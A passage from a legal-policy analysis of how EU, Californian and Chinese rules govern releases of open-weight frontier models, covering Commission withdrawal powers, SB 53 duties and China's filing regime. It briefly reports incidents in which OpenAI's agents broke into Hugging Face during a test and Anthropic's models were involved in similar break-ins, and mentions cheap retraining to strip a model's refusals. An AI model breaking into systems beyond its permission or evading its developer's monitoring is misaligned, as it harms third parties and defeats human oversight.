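| Fine the developer (Article 101) | Can punish a refusal to cooperate and discourage a careless release | Can punish a breach but not undo the release |

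An information request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate the risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 experts, according to Foo's Reuters report *La responsable européenne des technologies estime que l'Union est « bien armée »*.

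Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, the European Commission can ask for the weights and source code of a model it is evaluating, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access the developer's employees have. It can also require the developer to turn off logging so that the company cannot follow what the evaluators are testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026.

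Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a developer withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores the request, so it works much like an order. The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. For a restriction, withdrawal or recall, the Act requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate, though a court would probably still expect strong evidence for such a drastic step. The AI Office can hold a formal dialogue with the developer before the Commission makes a request. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

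The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules for general-purpose models, ignores a request, gives misleading information, or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up that earns €50 million a year could be fined 30% of its turnover. Foo gives a maximum of 7%, but that rate applies to banned AI practices.

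The Commission plans to use these formal powers only where dialogue is not enough. Its FAQ describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". Dialogue makes sense for a closed model because the developer can fix problems while the talks continue. For open weights, it works only if, before the release date, the talks finish or the developer agrees to wait.

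### Whether the Commission could act before release

Article 5(3) of the 2026 implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including measures that prevent a model "from being made available on the market". The Commission needs a reason for urgency, such as a risk of serious damage to health, and a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the AI Act. Such a finding is based on first appearances and doesn't require a full investigation.

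An interim order is probably the strongest tool the EU has against a dangerous open-weight release, but it requires an apparent breach. Crossing the threshold without notifying the Commission, skipping the evaluation or refusing to answer questions would each qualify. It would be harder to act against a developer that had notified on time, tested its model and honestly concluded that the risk was acceptable. The Commission would have to find that the assessment or safeguards appeared inadequate, perhaps within weeks and with little access to the model.

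A developer could also challenge the order in court. The regulation is based on two provisions of the AI Act that let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that lead to fines. A developer might argue that these arrangements cannot include a new power to keep a product off the market. No court appears to have considered this yet.

A company could also object that it is not a provider until it releases its model, since the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. This is hard to sustain because the Commission expects developers to notify it while they are still developing a model, and Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may even cover models that a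 company uses internally and never releases. Still, the objection is stronger for a foreign developer that has never offered a model in the EU than for one with products already there.

The Commission has limited capacity to test models quickly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the evaluation unit shortly before its enforcement powers took effect. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that 40 AI Office staff work on safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even smaller than the unit that oversees them. In September 2026, etailment's *EU-Kommission* reported that the Commission was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with OpenAI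 and Anthropic about them. That should help with closed models from those two companies, but a Chinese developer's open-weight model might be released without any such preparation.

Insiders may give the Commission earlier warning than official notifications. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a whistleblower tool for people working with model providers to report possible violations securely. An employee who knew that a company had skipped its safety tests could use it before the model's release. Companies that build products on a model have their own complaints channel, but they usually get the model only when everyone else does.

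### Withdrawing a model that people have downloaded

The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products. Withdrawal is meant to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is meant to get a system back from the companies that use it, take it out of service or disable it. Article 93 applies both measures to models, but the Act does not adapt either definition to them.

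If the Commission asked a developer to withdraw an open-weight model, the developer could delete the files from its own pages, stop selling API access to the model in the EU, and ask its business partners to stop offering it. These steps would prevent some new downloads and reduce the developer's API income.

A recall would achieve less, because the developer has no reliable list of who downloaded the files. It could publish a notice asking users to delete the model, and a court might accept that the developer had done what it could, since a recall is defined by what the measure aims to do. A responsible company would probably follow the notice, but someone who wanted the model for a cyberattack would not.

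The Commission can use Article 93 only against the model's provider. A hosting site such as Hugging Face is not the provider of the models that others upload. Anyone can upload a copy, including one that has been renamed or compressed to use less memory, and the copies often belong to people other than the developer. The AI Act regulates distributors of AI systems but not distributors of models, so it gives the Commission no direct way to make a host remove these copies.

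The EU's Digital Services Act may fill part of this gap. A hosting service can be liable for illegal content if it knows about the content and doesn't act quickly, and national authorities can order its removal. The Act's definition of illegal content is broad and might cover weights that the Commission had ordered off the market. This is untested, and a host could argue that the order applied to the developer and did not make the files illegal. Hosts might remove the files anyway to avoid the dispute, but copies would remain on sites outside the EU and on file-sharing networks, where European users could find them.

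A withdrawal also does not expressly forbid European companies that already use the model to keep running their own copies. If a product built on the model endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, national authorities can order the company to correct or withdraw it. According to Mondaq's briefing, the AI Office supervises such products itself only when the same company or group made both the model and the product, or when the product is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Removing a widely used model from European products could therefore require separate cases in many countries.

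A company selling to banks or hospitals would probably replace a withdrawn model quickly, because its customers would object to the model and updates would stop. Withdrawal would therefore reduce lawful use in Europe more than deliberate misuse, which is the main danger of the abilities that Article 55 is meant to control.

### Models released before August 2025

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Providers of models that were on the EU market before the rules took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). Until then, the Commission cannot fault them for failing to meet Article 55 for those models.

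The grace period applies to individual models, so a developer with an old model on the market gets no extra time for a new one. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, three days too late to qualify.

It is less clear which deadline applies to later versions of older models. The Commission treats everything a developer builds on the same main training run as one model. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and then continued training it to make V3.1, which came out in August 2025, after the rules took effect. DeepSeek could argue that V3.1 is the same model as V3 and so also has until August 2027 to comply. If the Commission accepted this, developers could keep improving an old open-weight model for two years without complying with the new rules. The Commission might instead decide that a new version with much greater abilities needs its own assessment. The purpose of the rules supports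 that reading, but the wording of the guidelines favors the developer's.

For weights that are already public, the 2027 deadline mainly requires paperwork. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and reported that its training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the systemic-risk threshold. By August 2027, Meta will have to assess the model's risks and document it. If the assessment found a serious danger, Meta could warn users and remove its own copy. The Commission also accepts in its guidelines that developers of older models may be unable to retrain them or to recover all the information about their training data, as long as they disclose and justify the gaps.

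### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it asked more than 30 companies for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's briefing gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is more likely because he is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU and saw the process from their side. Borak (2026) also reported the requests on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so 29 August must be too late for at least some of them. The later date may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests, which she published over the weekend of 29 August, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report.

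The Commission sent two sets of questions. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations, and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Virkkunen as saying that about ten companies with the most advanced models received the first set and about 20 the second. These figures fit the reported total better than Mondaq's account that more than 30 companies received the second set alone. The Commission also sent the companies guidance on how outsiders should evaluate their models.

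Mätzler notes that the documents were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Despite the title, answering is not optional, because the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request, as Stan reports.

The Commission at first declined to name any recipients of its requests, but Virkkunen later confirmed to Reuters and dpa that they included Chinese companies. She told dpa that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests and that several Chinese companies had also received binding ones. Neither report names the Chinese companies or specifies whether they had to answer the safety questions, the copyright questions or both. Virkkunen told Reuters that the most capable models on the market came from the United States and China, so some Chinese developers may well be among the ten or so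 that received the safety questions. MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* cites an internal document showing that the AI Office was already closely monitoring DeepSeek over concerns about government surveillance, military use and misuse.

These requests may lead to an investigation, but they do not mean that a company has broken the law. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (14 October 2026) treated the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as the first test of whether the Commission would enforce the Act. By early December, the Commission did not appear to have opened formal proceedings against any developer or asked for any model, open or closed, to be withdrawn.

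## California's SB 53 and its treatment of published weights

A developer that publishes a frontier model's weights has the same duties under California's SB 53 as one that offers its model only through an API. The law, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, and its main rules begin at section 22757.10 of the state's Business and Professions Code. Developers must publish information about their models, and large developers must also publish and follow a safety policy.

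SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk and gives no agency the power to stop a release. A developer that finds a serious danger in its model and reports it honestly can still publish the weights if its own policy allows it.

The law probably reaches beyond Californian companies. According to Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025), it does not explicitly limit its rules to developers based in the state, and California will probably try to apply them to any company that sells AI products there. Applying the rules would be easier with a company that has Californian customers than with a foreign developer that only uploads weights to a public site.

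### Why publishing weights counts as deployment

The duties that matter most for a release apply when a developer "deploys" a frontier model. Section 22757.11(e) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, defines this as making the model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Anyone who downloads a model's weights can do all of these things, whereas an API customer can use the model and combine it with other software but cannot copy it. The definition therefore fits a published model at least as well as a closed one.

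Under SB 53, a developer does not deploy a model by making it available to a third party mainly for help in developing or evaluating it. The developer can therefore send the weights to an outside laboratory for testing without publishing anything first. It would have a weak argument that this exception also covers a public download labelled a research preview, because most people who download a model want to use it for their own purposes.

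SB 53 has no open-source exemption, so giving a model away or releasing it under a permissive licence does not reduce a developer's duties. The act mentions open source only in requiring the state's Department of Technology to consider the views of the "open-source community", among other groups, when it reviews the act's definitions. Sites that host published weights have no duties under the act unless they also train frontier models.

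### What every frontier developer owes and what only large ones owe

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include parent companies, so a small laboratory that belongs to a technology group can count as large.

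| Duty | Every frontier developer | Additional duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report, before or at release | Give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use | Summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under its framework |
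| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and follow one, and review it at least once a year |
| Risks from internal use | None | Send summaries of its assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report them to the same office within 15 days of discovery, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
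| Honesty | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages it | Make no such statement about its compliance with its framework |
| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish safety staff who report serious dangers or violations | Provide an anonymous internal reporting channel |

Most of the act's requirements apply only to developers that pass both the compute and the revenue thresholds (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publish the weights with a one-page report. The report would have to list the languages the model supports, but the start-up would not have to test whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

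The transparency report adds little work for most developers of open-weight models. They can include the information in the model card, a description they usually publish with the weights. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments there, which makes omissions easier for outsiders to notice.

A developer can publish the report at the same time as the weights, and the act does not require it to notify the state beforehand. California may therefore learn of an open release when everyone else does, whereas a developer in the EU normally has to notify the Commission when it plans a training run above the threshold.

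### The review before release

A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks it finds, and uses outside evaluators. The ten also include how it secures unreleased weights, a duty that no longer covers a model once the developer has published its weights.

Section 22757.12(a)(4), which matters most for open weights, requires the framework to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards as part of the decision to deploy a model. Publishing weights is deployment, so the developer must have a procedure for this review and follow it before publishing them.

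The act does not specify how the review should treat safeguards that users can remove, so a developer might test the model only as released, with its refusals intact. But the act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk from the developer's activities, including deployment, and retraining to disable safeguards is so common that a developer could hardly claim not to have foreseen it. An assessment that ignored retraining might also make the developer's public statements about the model's risks misleading.

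### Penalties without a power to stop a release

Under section 22757.15, a large frontier developer is liable for a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the National Law Review notes that private citizens cannot sue over a breach of the act.

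For a developer with revenues just above $500 million, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of yearly revenue. The EU can fine a developer of that size up to €15 million. The Californian total could be higher if a court counted several violations, but the act does not specify how to count them, for example whether publishing five versions of a model without the required reports is one violation or five.

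Small frontier developers have duties under the act, but the penalty section covers only large ones. The attorney general might instead use California's Unfair Competition Law against small developers. That law covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and courts have long accepted breaches of other statutes as unlawful practices. A small developer could reply that the legislature chose not to penalise it.

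The act does not require developers to get approval before a release, and it does not let the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services delay one. It would protect an employee who assesses safety risks from retaliation for warning the attorney general that a planned release was dangerous. But the act lets courts grant injunctions only to protect whistleblowers, so the attorney general would need a different law to stop the developer from publishing the weights.

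### Whether a developer can follow a lax policy and publish dangerous weights

SB 53 lets a large developer choose its own limits. For example, a company's framework might forbid publishing a model's weights only if the model would enable a complete beginner to make a biological weapon unaided. Its tests might then show that the model gives expert-level help to trained biologists but not quite enough help to beginners. If the company reviews the results, finds that the model passes its rule, publishes the weights and describes the tests in its transparency report, it has probably met every duty in the act.

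Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the act asks companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". He was criticising how little the act requires, but his description is close to the text, which lets a developer change its plan but not break it or lie about it.

The attorney general could argue that a plan with no real mitigation does not qualify as a framework, because section 22757.11(g) defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A developer of open weights would be particularly vulnerable to this argument if its only safeguard was training the model to refuse dangerous requests, because users can easily remove that safeguard. But the act does not specify how much mitigation is enough, so a developer that had also filtered some dangerous material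 out of its training data could argue that it had mitigated the risk.

A developer can also loosen its framework shortly before a release. If it makes a "material modification", a term the act does not define (DLA Piper, 2025), it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A company could amend its framework on 1 June, publish a model's weights on 2 June and wait until 1 July to publish the amended framework. That would be legally risky, because the old framework would still be on its website and might mislead the public about how the company had decided to release the model. A careful company would publish the amended framework and its reasons on the day it made the change, and the state would then have little to object to under the act.

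Publicity may restrain a developer more than the penalties do. A large developer that releases dangerous weights has to publish a summary of the evidence of the danger, which customers, insurers and later a victim's lawyers can read. This pressure is weakened because the developer can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

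Compliance with SB 53 does not protect a developer from other laws. Section 5(c) of the act preserves duties and remedies under those laws, so people harmed by a published model could still sue the developer for negligence if they could show that the release caused their injuries.

### Harms that the definition leaves out

A large developer's assessments only have to cover "catastrophic risk", which the act limits to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

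The condition about human oversight excludes one of the most likely misuses of open weights. If a criminal group directs a downloaded model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, the attack falls outside that part of the definition, however much damage it does, because people are overseeing the model. The same attack might count if the group gave the model a target and left it to work alone.

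The act also excludes risks from information that a model provides if it is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". The exclusion clearly covers a model that repeats a chemistry textbook's account of a nerve agent. It probably does not cover a model that examines a user's failed experiment and explains what to change, because advice on that particular failure is not publicly available elsewhere.

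A harder case is a model that combines steps scattered across a hundred scientific papers into one working procedure. Although each step is public, the procedure is not, and finding and ordering the steps may be the part that needs expertise. The words "substantially similar form" suggest that the risk should count, but a developer could still argue that any competent researcher could have compiled the same procedure.

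Because the exclusion compares a model's output only with sources other than foundation models, a developer cannot use it to dismiss a danger on the grounds that earlier open models give the same answers. This weakens the marginal-risk argument for open releases. However, if someone posted an earlier model's answers on a website, a developer might claim that the website was the public source. Developers can also still consider rival models when they set the thresholds in their own frameworks.

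The rules for reporting incidents have a similar gap. One kind of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury. A permissive licence authorises everyone to modify the weights, so if someone removes an open model's safeguards and uses it to injure one person, the developer may have nothing to report under that heading. The developer would still have to report harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk if it found out that its model was involved.

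### How later training counts towards the threshold

SB 53 counts the compute used in a model's original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A company that publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations has no duties under the act. If it trains the same model with another 3 × 10^25, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26, and the company must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the new version.

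SB 53 does not mention compute used to generate training data, which the European Commission counts toward a model's total training compute. A developer that generated much of its data with another model could therefore argue that its total is lower under SB 53 than under the EU rules.

The act is less clear about outsiders who fine-tune an open model. If a firm uses 10^24 operations to remove refusals from a model trained with 2 × 10^26, the altered model is still a frontier model, because its total includes the original run. But the act defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", and this firm used only 10^24. On that reading, the firm has no duties under the act when it publishes the altered weights.

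On the more natural reading, a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself. The EU's indicative limit for the same model would be a third of the original training compute, or about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. A stricter reading of the Californian law would count the original training compute toward the total of everyone who builds on the model, so a student who fine-tuned it on one rented chip and posted the result online would become a frontier developer. A court would probably reject this reading because it is hard to reconcile with the legislature's stated aim of avoiding burdens on smaller companies.

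The original developer probably doesn't have to report on the altered version either, because the act requires a report from a frontier developer that deploys a substantially modified model, and here the outsider deploys it. *More on SB 53* treats this as an open question, and points out that the developer may not know about the modification or who made it. If neither has to report, the version without safeguards can spread with no risk assessment of its own, and the state has to rely on what the original developer anticipated.

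### SB 1047 and the objections from open-source developers

California came close to adopting a much stricter law in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, introduced SB 1047 that February. The first version would have required developers to determine before release that a powerful model "lacks hazardous capabilities" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). The bill targeted models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, according to a 2024 analysis for the California State Assembly.

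The California Legislature replaced that requirement before passing the bill, but the final text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* still went well beyond disclosure. It would have prohibited a developer from making a model publicly available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon. That rule would have applied to published weights, and a developer could not have satisfied it by writing a permissive policy.

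According to the digest on LegiPlex, a legislative database, SB 1047 would also have required developers to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down completely before they began training it. Open-source developers objected that nobody can shut down copies on other people's computers. The legislature partly addressed this objection by limiting the shutdown duty in the final bill to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. A developer that had published its weights could then have complied by shutting down its own copies, so the duty would have done little against a dangerous open model.

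Open-source developers worried more about SB 1047's treatment of derivative models, meaning copies and altered versions of an original. Under the final text, a version remained a derivative unless someone fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not cause critical harm. A company that published its weights would therefore have had to consider what strangers could do with cheap retraining, a risk for which SB 53 largely makes no one responsible. Critics argued that no developer could foresee every modification and that fear of liability would discourage companies from publishing weights.

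Both arguments have some force. A developer can test whether removing its model's refusals exposes a dangerous ability, and because the removal costs a few hundred dollars, it makes sense to hold the developer responsible for it. It is much harder to predict what a skilled team could add with 10^25 operations and its own secret data. SB 1047 put both modifications in the same category.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Lima-Strong quotes his objection that it could give the public "a false sense of security" by focusing on only the most advanced models. He then set up a group of researchers, whose June 2025 report recommended more limited measures. Wiener revised SB 53 to match the report more closely. The new bill omitted the shutdown duty, which critics had called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy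 Forum's *California's SB 53*. It also had no equivalent to the ban on unreasonably risky releases or the duties for derivatives.

Legislators weakened SB 53 further before passing it. The July 2025 version would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the enacted version only requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators. A September analysis for the Assembly shows that legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the exclusion for public information and narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

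### Enforcement in 2026

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 concerned a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. In February 2026 the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had violated the act when it released the coding model. The dispute was partly over whether the rules were clear, and the group argued that OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. That month Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building up an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

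On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 would penalise that failure if the policies were part of the company's published framework.

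California probably chose the laws it sued under because of SB 53's limits. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. SB 53 offers only civil penalties. Its reporting rules also may not have covered the attack, since nobody died and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. The attack might have counted as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

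OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. The case is undecided and does not concern published weights, but if the state wins, it could try the same approach against a developer about to publish a dangerous model. The Unfair Competition Law lets a court issue an injunction against someone who "proposes to engage" in an unfair practice, so the state would not have to wait for the harm. It would have to learn of the release in time and persuade a judge that publishing the weights was itself unlawful or unfair. A developer that had followed SB 53 would have a good answer to the claim that publication was unlawful, but not necessarily to the claim that it was unfair.

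In August, OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposed changes respond to the Hugging Face attack and would not restrict the release of weights.

### Other Californian bills

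As introduced in 2025, neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 set separate rules for published weights or gave the state power to block a release, so they would affect open weights only indirectly. SB 813 would let approved private organisations certify AI models, and developers could use the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. That defence would be hard to apply to an open model, because the copy that caused an injury might behave quite differently from the certified one. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors.

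SB 1000, a 2026 bill on labelling AI-generated content, would affect open models more directly. It would require developers to make the hidden labels in their models' output permanent or extremely hard to remove, to the extent technically feasible. Anyone who runs an image generator on their own computer can delete the code that adds the label, so developers of open models would have to rely heavily on the feasibility condition. The bill deals with deceptive content, not with models that could help people build weapons or attack networks.

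By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. Only the legislature can change them. In the act's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Many open-weight models are in one of these groups, including DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training compute Epoch AI estimates at well below the act's threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 imposes no duties on developers for models below that threshold, however capable they prove to be.

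## China's filing rules, which cover public services and not weights

A company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China normally has to file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, but a company that only uploads a model's weights does not. China's main rules on generative AI regulate the service, meaning the running system that responds to users. The EU and California treat publishing weights as putting a model on the market or deploying it, so publication brings duties there. China proposed separate export controls on weights in October 2026.

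The main rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. They set no compute threshold, so a small company's chatbot may need a filing, but a model's weights do not, even if it was trained with 10^26 FLOP.

### What triggers a filing

Under Article 2, the Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide the mainland public with a service that produces text, images, audio, video or other content. Article 22's definition of a provider includes those who offer such services through an API, so a developer that sells API access can be a provider even if other companies build the apps. The Measures do not cover a chatbot offered only abroad or only in Hong Kong.

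Every provider must label generated images and videos, handle complaints, stop producing illegal content it discovers, and act against users who break the law. Article 17 also requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define this phrase, but regulators seem to interpret it broadly. Even Mercedes-Benz's virtual assistant went through the national procedure, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025).

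Such a service needs two filings. For the algorithm filing, the provider registers its algorithm under rules that China introduced in 2022 for recommendation systems such as news feeds. For the generative AI filing, which the CAC runs under the Measures, the provider submits a safety assessment through the CAC's local office. This second filing works more like an approval than a notification. For example, Beijing's government announced that the Mercedes assistant had passed a review by several national authorities.

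Regulators punish violations mainly under China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, the Measures let regulators issue a warning, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. App stores also enforce the rules. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, describes how a leading store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps two weeks before the Measures took effect because they lacked the licences needed to operate in China. Three years later, the CAC reported that the first phase of a clean-up campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

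### What the safety assessment tests

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, sets out how to assess a service for filing. It is a recommended standard, not a law, but a provider that ignored it would probably struggle to complete its filing. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud helped draft it.

The standard lists 31 types of risk. Seventeen of them cover discrimination and content that the state considers illegal or harmful, such as subversion, separatism and damage to the national image. The others include copyright infringement, privacy violations and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine and finance. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must contain none of these risks. They also ask at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it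 should answer. It must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second.

The 90% requirement applies to the model's output before any filtering. Developers therefore have to train acceptable answers into the weights, and the effects of that training remain if they publish the weights. According to an article in War on the Rocks, DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the army's crushing of the Tiananmen Square protests on 4 June 1989. The filing rules thus influence open-weight models indirectly, although anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them.

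None of the 31 types specifically covers help with building weapons or breaking into networks, and the tests do not measure how capable a model is, so a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws could pass. In an earlier guideline, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the standards committee TC260 told providers to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The guideline set no test for these dangers, and the 2025 standard does not repeat the warning.

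### Why publishing weights does not trigger a filing

Article 22 defines generative AI technology as models and related technologies that can generate content. Article 2 applies to the use of that technology to provide a service. Published weights are the technology, and they generate nothing until someone runs them. Article 2 also excludes companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering a service to the mainland public.

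The drafting history supports this reading. The CAC's April 2023 draft covered both "developing" and using generative AI products to serve the public, as Han Kun's comparison of the two texts shows. The final version dropped "developing" and added the exclusion. Han Kun's *平衡与发展* (2023) concludes that this greatly reduced the compliance burden during model development and reassured companies that wanted to use generative AI internally.

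The duties in the Measures are also poorly suited to downloadable weights. A provider must sign an agreement with registered users, keep its service stable and suspend people who misuse it. A developer cannot do any of this for people who download its weights.

A regulator could make two arguments that the Measures cover weights, but neither is very convincing. The first is that Article 22 includes services provided through APIs "and other means", and a download could be another means of giving the public a text generator. However, "other means" refers to ways of providing a service. The second is that the exclusion protects only organisations that have not offered a service to the public, and DeepSeek has, but a company that runs one service doesn't have to file for everything else it makes. Chinese developers have regularly published weights since the Measures took effect, and the CAC counts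 services and apps in its notices of completed filings.

The rules on "deep synthesis", which took effect in January 2023, come closer to covering developers. They apply to technology that generates text, speech, images and similar content. According to Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), both service providers and their "technical supporters" must file their algorithms if the service can shape public opinion. A developer whose weights run inside someone else's popular chatbot is arguably a technical supporter, especially if it has a contract with the chatbot company. The case is weaker if the company just downloaded the weights. Even if the rules applied, the developer would have to register an algorithm only after somebody had built a service on the weights, and it would not need permission to publish them.

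### One company, two acts

Suppose DeepSeek has a filed chat app, trains a new model and uploads the weights. The Measures don't require it to file or test the weights, or to tell the CAC about the upload.

On 1 April DeepSeek adds the same model to its app. It must update its algorithm filing if the registered details have changed, and the 2025 standard calls for a new in-house safety assessment after an important update. It must also label images, monitor what users enter and handle complaints. If the assessment finds that the model gives unacceptable answers, DeepSeek can keep it out of the app, but by then the weights have been public for a month.

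A developer that releases the weights and updates its app on the same day will probably have run the content tests beforehand, so the published weights are tested even though the law does not require it. A university that publishes weights but runs no public service has no such reason to test them.

Alibaba could trigger the filing rules by letting visitors from mainland China try a model in a text box on its download page. That is a service, even if the page also offers the weights for free. The same applies to a cloud company that runs an open-weight model and offers it to the public through an API.

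The rules can also cover a model whose weights are on the user's device. Three of the services that completed their filing in September and October 2026 run on phones, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The 2025 standard requires providers of these services to check output against keyword lists, keep safety logs and send updates when the phone is online. These requirements don't apply when someone downloads an open-weight model to a laptop, because nobody is providing a service.

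### Building a public service on published weights

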